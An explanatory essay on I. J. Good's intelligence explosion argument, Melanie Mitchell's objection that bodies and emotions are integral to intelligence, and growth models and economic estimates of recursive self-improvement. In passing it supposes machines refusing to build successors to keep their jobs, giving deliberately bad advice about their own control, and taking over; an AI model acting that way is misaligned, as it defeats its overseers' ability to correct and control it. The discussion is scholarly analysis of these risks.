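# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument and the objection that bodies, emotions and irrationality are part of general intelligence

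## The argument and the objection in outline

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth in machine intelligence that results when machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. The British statistician I. J. Good predicted one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which is mostly about memory, meaning and the brain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument and notes that the event is now often called "the singularity".

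Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

The objection is that human intelligence is a tightly connected whole, in which reasoning depends on the body, the emotions and biases that look irrational. These apparent defects may help people cope with so many kinds of situation. A machine with the breadth of a human mind and the speed and precision of a computer, but none of the human limits, may therefore be impossible.

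The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this case in a 2019 newspaper essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, though she says she cannot prove it. She argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell and does not mention Good. But she doubts that a machine could outclass people in every area while keeping all the advantages of a computer, and readers of Good usually picture his machine as doing both.

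### Good and Mitchell

Good (1916–2009) had just finished a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge when he started work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 27 May 1941. He worked there with Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher, and later in the group whose work led to the Colossus computer. After the war he researched computers at Manchester, then returned to government codebreaking until 1959. When the 1965 paper came out, he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. From 1967 he taught statistics at Virginia Tech. Stanley Kubrick consulted him about supercomputers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

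Good's scientific reputation rests largely on Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and gives a rule for revising it as evidence comes in. His 1965 paper reflects this work. It defines reasoning as logic plus probability, and the rational choice as the one with the highest expected value, allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but in 1998, according to his assistant Leslie Pendleton, he wrote that he suspected such a machine would cause human extinction.

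Mitchell has spent her career in the field she criticises. She completed her doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Her dissertation was on Copycat, a program that models how people make analogies, and she still works on abstraction and analogy in people and machines. According to her curriculum vitae, she was a professor at Portland State University from 2004 to 2020 and has been one at the Santa Fe Institute since then. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the fullest statement of her position, she recalls that in 1990 people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications because the field's reputation had collapsed after it promised too much.

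### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence", which in one sense is a matter of results. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and robots, so they looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with an environment. Most also mention success, which implies a goal, and many stress learning, which implies that the environment can be surprising. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that takes in signals from its surroundings and acts on them.

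They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π stands for the agent and μ for an environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts most. No program can calculate K for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a test that anyone could run exactly.

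The weighting is based on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects this way of weighting environments. That criticism doesn't affect the verbal definition, which is the one that matters here. The verbal definition doesn't specify which goals the agent has or how it achieves them. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and they allow that different capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect.

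In the other sense, intelligence is the integrated set of capacities that humans have. Mitchell includes emotions, desires, a strong sense of selfhood and a commonsense understanding of the world among them, and doubts that they can be separated. Anyone who uses the word this way will hesitate to apply it to a system that gets similar results by other means.

An example of Russell's, which Mitchell quotes to criticise it, shows how both sides can sound right. Engineers give a superintelligent machine the job of returning atmospheric carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and the machine decides to do this by reducing the human population to zero. Suppose that it could carry out this plan against all resistance and do equally well at any other job. By Legg and Hutter's definition, it would be extremely intelligent despite its disastrous goal, because the definition does not depend on whether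 goals are good. By the other definition, it would be hardly intelligent, since any sensible adult knows that people who ask for a better climate do not want everyone dead. Russell and Mitchell could therefore agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

The disagreement is also about whether the machine could be built, however, and not only about what "intelligence" means. To carry out its plan, the machine would have to predict what people will do, and probably win some of them over. If that takes the same common sense that would have let it see the plan was mad, then nobody could build the machine, and Mitchell would be right even under Legg and Hutter's definition. Only this stronger form of the objection threatens Good's argument, which depends on what a machine can do and not on whether its mind resembles ours.

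### General intelligence, superintelligence and the loop between them

General intelligence is the ability to cope with many kinds of task and with new situations. A program that can only play chess does not have it, even if it beats every grandmaster. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to the early 2000s, when some researchers wanted to return to the field's original goal of reproducing intelligence as a whole. Science Friday quotes a description by Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, that sets the threshold at nearly any cognitive task that humans can do. But Science News, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, found limited agreement on what the term means and no clear way to measure artificial general intelligence.

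Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is similar, but requires superiority in all intellectual activities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking minds on a single scale, and expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. A machine with such uneven abilities would meet neither definition, even if it excelled at designing AI systems.

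Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains in ability help produce further gains. Good allowed for the improved machine to be either a separate successor or the old machine with new equipment. This process can continue without causing an intelligence explosion. If the first round adds 10 points of ability on some scale and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20 points. Good's conclusion requires gains that shrink more slowly than this, if they shrink at all.

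### How developers train a language model

Much of the recent evidence for and against the objection comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. It first learns to predict the next word in a passage by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every "token", which may be only part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers that set the strengths of the connections, so that the word that came next becomes more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion such numbers. The model next practises on some sample conversations. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores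 may be based on which of several replies human workers choose as the best, or on an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, and that it would learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

People already disagree about existing AI systems along the lines of the two definitions. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, two philosophers and two computer scientists, argue in a *Nature* commentary that machines with general intelligence now exist if we judge them by reasonable standards and without human-centred bias (Daily Nous reported it under the headline *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell emphasises how different the same technology's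 errors are from ours. She grants that these systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but points out that they have no body, no sense of self and no desires of their own.

### The question that decides the dispute

It is unclear whether anyone can separate what makes human thinking general from what makes it slow, emotional and biased. Mitchell herself lists a version of this question among the open questions at the end of her 2021 paper. According to the summary of one of her talks in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, these human traits might be design quirks of our species, or they might be "convergent design features" that any generally intelligent system needs to some degree. The summary warns against hastily assuming that they are quirks.

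One night at Bletchley, Good failed to break a message that the Germans had enciphered twice, with two different settings. While asleep before his next shift, he dreamed that they had applied the settings in the opposite order to the usual one. He tried this the next day and it worked. The need for sleep is one of the limitations that a machine supposedly escapes, but here sleep seems to have helped. A tireless machine would surely have solved this problem by trying both orders, but it is less clear that tirelessness would be enough for harder problems. Sleep helps the brain consolidate what it has learned, and a machine that keeps learning may also need some way to add new knowledge without damaging the old. It would then need a functional analogue of sleep, a different part that does the same job. It is unclear whether the machine would also have to be idle for eight hours a night.

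The force of the objection depends on what emotions, biases and the body each do for human intelligence, and whether a machine could do the same job without the human drawbacks. If it could, the objection would be true of people, but Good's machine would still be possible. If it could not, machines with the breadth of human intelligence would also have some of our slowness and bias. Good's argument would then depend on whether such machines, which people could still copy and run in large numbers, could improve one another fast enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

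## What Good argued in 1965

Good argues for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences near the start of a paper of about fifty pages, in a section on whether an ultraintelligent machine would be worth its price. He never expands on the argument.

Good had held this view for some time before 1965. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a lecture printed by IBM, Good (1959) predicted that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. When he made the same point in 1965, he cited a book review he had published in 1951. Also in 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. Good described a particular way this could happen, in which machines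 would take over the design of machines.

### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument already outlined has four steps:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

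Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot be false, but it does not show that anyone can build one. His claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity is also nearly true by definition, if "design" means only the thinking. But making a better machine usually takes more than thinking. Good says that in his own project, the right settings for a neural network would have to come from "successive approximation, using speculation, theory, and experiment", and he worries that without better theory this might require a prohibitive amount of experimentation. An ultraintelligent machine would presumably have better theories and need fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for their results.

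It is less obvious that the machine could design something better than itself. The premises imply only that it could design better machines than any human can. Good probably reasoned that if humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on their work. But he defined the machine by comparison with individual people, and the first one would surely be designed by a large team drawing on decades of research. It could be a far better designer than any member of that team and still not outdo the whole team.

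An intelligence explosion also depends on a better machine being possible. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as finding information, and the main hope of an explosion in science would lie in specially bred men and women. In a note, he suggested that there might be a ceiling because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise and might become "mentally unbalanced", just as a business or a country can be too large. Such a limit would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are.

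Good preferred other explanations. Human neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and our heads may be as large as they can be without making us top-heavy. A machine's builders could make its head as large as they liked. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, a much weaker claim than "unquestionably".

Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone, because an explosion has to be fast and none of the premises is about time. In the 1962 essay, he explains that "explosive" means far faster than any science has ever developed. Development that fast requires each new machine to be a large enough improvement on the last one and to arrive soon enough after it. Good offers no growth equation or estimate to show that the improvements would not shrink too quickly.

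Good considered whether the machine would cooperate. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could improve itself instead. This would satisfy a machine that feared being replaced, but not one that had another reason to refuse.

### Why "double the cost" matters so much

Good's argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses the cleverest human. People would have to build that machine without ultraintelligent help, so Good also needs a reason to think they could do so.

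Good was replying to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought that if anyone could build one, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent machine "at double the cost".

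How soon ultraintelligent machines would follow the first human-level ones depends on this guess. If twice the money is enough to turn ordinary human ability into ultraintelligence, they will follow soon. If it takes a thousand times the money, or a new idea, machines could stay near the human level for a long time, and Good's reasoning about ultraintelligent machines would not yet apply. This guess is also the part of Good's argument that Mitchell's objection would weaken most, because if human intelligence works only as a balanced whole, more spending on parts of it may not produce a greater intelligence.

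The 1965 paper gives no calculation for the figure, but Good had offered some reasoning for an earlier version of the claim in 1962. He wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but a machine equivalent to a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how they had built it, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

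By 1965 Good had changed his benchmark from a lizard to an ape. He now thought that most of the difficulty would be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, because a baby's first learning about objects and speech sounds seemed to him more remarkable than anything it learns later.

This reasoning gives the "double the cost" claim only modest support. The time evolution took to get from apes to humans is a poor guide to what the same step would cost an engineer. The small difference between Newton's brain and an ordinary one suggests that small differences in material can produce great differences in achievement. But Newton was still human, so his example does not show that a machine far more intelligent than him could be built at a similar cost.

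Two other remarks in the 1965 paper suggest that design matters much more than the number of components. Good cites a figure that gives whales about three times as many neurons as humans, and writes, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are not, tripling the number of components is not enough by itself. He also guesses that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might be as good as a carelessly designed one of 10¹³. Careful design would then make up for a 10,000-fold difference in components, so we can infer very little from a factor of two in cost unless we also know how good the design is.

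The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied on the same step when he restated Good's argument at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that if people can create a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter". He did not say what these beings would cost or why they should follow so soon. He also listed other routes to superhuman intelligence, such as large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain.

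Vinge also distinguishes two things that more money might buy: "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity", which is more than speed. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Doubling the spending on a human-level machine might well produce one that thinks twice as fast. But it is doubtful that this machine would "far surpass" every human in all intellectual activities, as Good's definition requires, because even a very fast mind of average ability might never have Newton's ideas.

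Vinge also describes how the process might fail. If single neurons do much more computing than most people believed, the hardware of the early 2000s would fall far short of a brain. Computers would then stop improving, because people could not automate the design work needed for further progress. Such a world would have very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

### The price, the proviso and the forecast

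Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive, so he tried to estimate what it would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had valued John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at no less than £100 billion, and Good used this amount as a unit, the keynes. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, or a million times as much (£10¹⁷).

Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, and thought that even this would be hard to raise without building the machine first. But a very small chance of success would justify spending that much. If success is worth a megakeynes, the gamble breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance.

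This calculation works only if success is certain to be good, and Good says that the sign of the machine's value is "uncertain". He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make humanity redundant. If the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, and about as likely, the expected value of success is close to zero, however large both are. So although the calculation gives investors a reason not to be put off by long odds, it doesn't establish whether the machine is desirable.

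The same uncertainty appears in Good's best-known sentence. He writes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the sentence often omit this condition. Barrat takes the condition to mean that Good did not expect humans to know how to control the machine and thought the machine would have to tell them.

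The condition is partly circular. Advice about control is useful only if the machine is already willing to help, because an unwilling machine could deliberately give bad advice. Good had been more direct in 1959, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". He thought an ultraintelligent machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to the 1965 paper, which gives the danger only a few clauses, but Good was certainly aware of the danger. In his 1959 lecture he had already said that the outcome could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem.

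Good also wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed that it would happen in 1978. The century ended without one, which shows that Good badly underestimated how long it would take to reach human-level machine intelligence, the stage he had called the hardest. The missed forecast does not refute his claim that an ultraintelligent machine would cause an explosion, because nobody built the machine, and it does not test the "double the cost" claim, because there was no human-level machine to spend twice as much on. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

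### The machine Good expected

According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Good consulted for IBM for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that could learn to recognise simple visual patterns. Barrat quotes Good as later saying he had thought neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

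Good was impressed by how much of the brain works at once. He expected computer parts to be about a million times faster than neurons, but thought the machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating together. His main reason was human memory. Neurons are too slow to search through everything a person knows one item at a time, so the brain must check a great many memories at once, much as someone might ask a whole audience whether there is a doctor in the house.

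Good also suggested how to connect the machine's artificial neurons. Each could contain a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency. A closer match would make the connection stronger. Rewarding the machine for a good response would improve the tuning. He thought each connection should change only occasionally, because a network that changed with every experience would be too unstable to be useful.

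Good wanted to join the neural network closely to an ordinary computer, which would do the more formal kinds of reasoning, and to a large store of information. The machine could record all its experiences on film and so have perfect recall. It might also be more rational than people. Good thought that people judge probabilities imperfectly partly because the full calculation is difficult, and that their brains may use only its first few terms. The attached computer might let the machine use more terms.

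So Good expected the combination that Mitchell doubts, but he expected to get it by adding a computer to something like a brain, not by removing everything human from the brain.

Good also expected the machine to have something like a body. He wrote that the designer must think about "the body as a whole, and not just the brain", because the machine would need an input and an output. It might have a field of vision, a sense of touch and control of artificial limbs. Since humans would do much of the teaching, they should be able to understand easily what the machine senses and does. Teaching would be easier if the machine were "somewhat of a robot", because a robot's actions are concrete.

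Good thought that the machine might need rest, too. He based this on a theory of the brain adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In this theory, when a person has a thought, a large group of neurons called a cell assembly is active for about half a second and suppresses most other activity in the cortex. When it breaks up, smaller groups within it, which Good calls subassemblies, stay active for some seconds and help determine the next thought. New subassemblies have little chance to organise during the day because active assemblies keep suppressing them, but sleep may give them that chance. A machine built on the same plan might therefore benefit from "periods of comparative rest", though not from being switched off.

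In 1962, Good had already answered the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. The first reply means that a machine could have something that functions like a desire without feeling anything, and the second allows that it might have real desires.

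Good imagines that the first ultraintelligent machine would learn as a child does, use its senses and limbs, and perhaps rest, so he does not assume a pure reason without a body. But his point differs from Mitchell's, because he recommends limbs to make teaching easier and never says that intelligence would be impossible without them. He also claims this resemblance to humans only for the first machine, since ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

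An editorial note at the end of the 1962 essay comes closer to the later objection. The editor writes that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they can get clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, now seems dated, but the general worry does not depend on it.

### Meaning as a way to save space

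Good thought that the machine would have to understand what it read and heard, because understanding leaves less information to store and handle. When people listen to speech, for example, they replace the exact sounds with words and then forget the sounds. Later they forget the words as well and remember only what the speaker meant.

To show how much this saves, he supposes that each proposition can be worded in a hundred ways and that the brain stores every wording separately. "The ferry is late" and "the boat has been delayed" would then be separate items. A proposition we associate with this one, such as "we will miss the train", also has a hundred wordings, so connecting every wording of one with every wording of the other takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 links. If the brain stores the two meanings instead, one link is enough. For N pairs of associated propositions, it needs N links rather than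 10,000N, and it stores only a hundredth as many items.

Good admits that his figure of a hundred is "a pure guess", but even with only ten wordings for each proposition, storing meanings would cut the number of links by a factor of a hundred. A machine with much more memory than we have would have less need to save space, but it would still have to search whatever it stored, so having fewer links would help it too.

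Meaning also helps with new situations. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and no one hears enough speech to learn from experience how closely the words in each pair are related. Yet a person who has never heard "ferry" and "fare" together can tell that they are related, because "bus" and "fare" are. Good's explanation is that the brain groups words that occur alongside similar words, and may then form a new assembly for the group, corresponding to a word such as "vehicle".

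This part of the paper gives some support to the view that human limits are useful. Good argued that understanding developed because the brain lacked the capacity to store everything separately, and he expected an ultraintelligent machine to use meanings for the same reason. But his argument depends on limits on storage and processing, which every physical machine has to some degree. His calculation does not involve the brain's particular limits, such as its slow neurons.

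### From "survival" to "extinction"

The evidence that Good came to expect extinction from the machine, and not survival, comes from a single document.

In 1998 Good received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award and wrote a short biography of himself in the third person for the occasion. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to James Barrat, who printed an extract in his book *Our Final Invention*. In the extract, Good repeats the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, explains that he wrote it during the Cold War, and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'"

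The IEEE Computer Society's award profile of Good confirms the prize and the year but does not include this remark, so the report depends on Barrat's copy. There is no particular reason to doubt that copy, since Barrat quotes the passage at some length and names the person who gave it to him. Virginia Tech's 2005 reissue of the paper still has "survival" in the opening sentence, but it was a reprint, so this is not evidence that Good had changed his mind back.

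The change was also less sudden than it looks. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965. According to its abstract, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) emphasises both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, and suggests starting an association to deal with the dangers.

Good seems to have changed his mind mainly about competition between countries. In 1962 he imagined that America and Russia might build the first two machines. The machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to merge into one, which he called a possible route to world government. By 1998 he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

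## When self-improvement accelerates and when it stalls

Good's argument doesn't include a growth equation, so it is compatible with machines that improve ever faster or soon level off. Philosophers and economists have since tried to work out what would lead to each outcome, and the first measurements from inside an AI company appeared in 2026.

### The premise Chalmers added

In 2010 Chalmers supplied the missing premise, that each AI system in a series can design a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some amount δ. The series begins with the first system more intelligent than any human, and δ is the amount by which that system surpasses its designer. If the premise holds, the series will eventually produce a superintelligence, which Chalmers describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A disaster or a decision to stop could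 still end the series before then.

Each system has to make a gain as large as the last one, even though it starts from a more advanced design. Chalmers argues that it can by assuming what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. A system 10% more intelligent than its designer would also be 10% better at design, so it should be able to make a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

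His evidence is that small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person of his time invented nothing comparable. This argument resembles Good's point about the "baby Newton" and has a similar weakness. Turing lived at a time when the computer could be invented, but a slightly better mind that came after him would not have had a comparable invention to make.

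Chalmers himself thought that denying the proportionality thesis might be the most promising way to resist the argument. Perhaps beyond some point each gain would be only half as large as the one before, and intelligence would level off. There might also be a ceiling on intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. In his reply to the 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

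### Bostrom's ratio and a growth equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the same problem as a ratio, with intelligence growing at a rate equal to "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, any gain in its intelligence also adds to optimisation power. Whether growth then speeds up or slows down depends on how recalcitrance changes.

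A simple equation covers all these cases:

dI/dt = a × I^r

I is the level of intelligence and t is time in years. The left-hand side is the rate at which intelligence rises. The constant a sets the initial pace, and r, the returns parameter, measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up further gains. If optimisation power is proportional to I, recalcitrance is proportional to I^(1−r). With r = 1, improvements stay equally hard to find as intelligence rises. A system four times as intelligent needs twice as much effort for the same improvement if r = 0.5, and half as much if r = 1.5.

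Suppose that a is 1 per year and intelligence starts at 1:

| Returns parameter | Solution | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | I = (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 4 | 36 |
| r = 1 | I = e^t | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| r = 1.5 | I = 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | no finite value | no finite value |

The times between doublings explain these differences. With r = 1, intelligence doubles every 0.69 years. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, so growth keeps slowing but never stops. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and intelligence grows without limit as year 2 approaches.

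No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, so with r = 1.5 the equation must stop being accurate before year 2. It still shows that growth would keep speeding up until something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of electricity, slowed it down.

The pace also depends on a. An r above 1 guarantees acceleration but not a fast start. With r = 1.5 and a = 0.01, intelligence would grow without limit only as year 200 approached. Growth can also be dramatic for a few years when r is below 1. With r = 0.5 and a = 10, intelligence would reach 36 in the first year and about 2,600 by year 10. That might well count as an explosion in Good's sense of growth far faster than any science has managed, even though its percentage growth rate would keep falling.

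### What the equation hides

The equation treats intelligence as one number, but intelligence has no known natural unit. If we measured the square root of I, the case where r = 0.5 would show steady growth of half a unit a year. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential growth at r = 1 would be a straight line. Whether intelligence is "accelerating" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. But if intelligence grows without limit in a finite time on one scale, it also does so on any other scale that has no upper end.

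A single number for intelligence also combines abilities that may not improve together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems improve the methods for training AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities speed up further AI progress. AI could therefore improve very quickly at optimising code, where a computer can check the results, but slowly at messier work.

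This would fall short of the explosion Good described, and it might not last. If finding better designs eventually takes judgement or common sense, a machine that lacks them will run out of improvements it can make alone. Mitchell's objection would then apply to the process of self-improvement as well as to the machine it is supposed to produce.

The equation also keeps r constant and leaves out everything research needs besides intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one. If each accounted for half the cost, the total would fall only by half even if AI made the process it can improve free. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a "growth spurt".

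### Thorstad's case for a stall

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of an explosion rest on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an ambitious claim needs strong evidence and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it, so he does not have to prove that r is below 1.

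One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The best-known evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace of doubling had stayed fairly steady only because the industry kept hiring. Thorstad argues that a self-improving machine would also use up the easy improvements first.

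Bottlenecks can also slow self-improvement. If AI did 90% of a research project a hundred times faster and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the whole project would go only about nine times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produced so much code at Anthropic, the company that makes it, that human review became the bottleneck.

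Thorstad also points to physical limits. Engineers cannot keep shrinking transistors that are already close to the size of a few atoms, and every computation needs energy. Even while hardware was improving exponentially, performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting rose much more slowly than the computing power used.

The argument about ideas is the most important of these, because it applies even to a machine with unlimited resources. But the evidence for it comes from industries in which better products did not do the research. Chips got denser, but they did not become chip designers. AI could be different, and a standard model in the economics of innovation shows why. Let A be the quality of the technology and R the amount of research effort. The rate of improvement is then:

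dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ is the return to putting in more effort at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6 and research effort stays fixed, the exponent on A is 0.4, so growth slows down. If AI instead does all the research and effective effort rises in proportion to A, the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.8, the exponent is 1.2, so growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find as quickly as before.

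Growth accelerates in this model whenever λ is greater than β. Thorstad's opponents can accept Bloom's evidence that β is well above zero, because it doesn't show whether the supply of AI researchers would grow fast enough to compensate. This reply shows that self-improvement need not stall just because ideas get harder to find, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion, so Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence still stands.

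His other reasons also have partial answers. A company with more capable AI can earn more and buy more chips, which relieves a shortage of computing power, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback to work more slowly than improvements in software. Physical limits restrict how far an explosion could go, but they would prevent one only if they lay close to human ability, and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of them.

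### Estimates for AI software

Cunningham and colleagues try to replace this argument about possibilities with numbers. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and computing power stayed fixed. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", which corresponds to an r above 1 in the growth equation.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Their estimate has three parts:

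1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. They estimate that both efficiency and effort have been tripling each year, which gives a return of 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. In practice, a tenfold improvement in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index.
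3. The response of research effort to capability is how much more research gets done when the AI that helps with it is one point better. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

They therefore calculate how large the third number would have to be. Suppose that one extra point raises research effort by 15%. With a return of 1, efficiency also rises by 15%, and multiplying that by 6.5 gives about one more point, which matches the original gain. Above 15%, the acceleration sustains itself, while below 15% each round adds less than the last.

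Cunningham and his colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a 9% increase for each of those points multiplies productivity by about four. Cunningham and his colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower. But they expect it to rise, because more recent improvements seem to have helped researchers more than earlier ones did.

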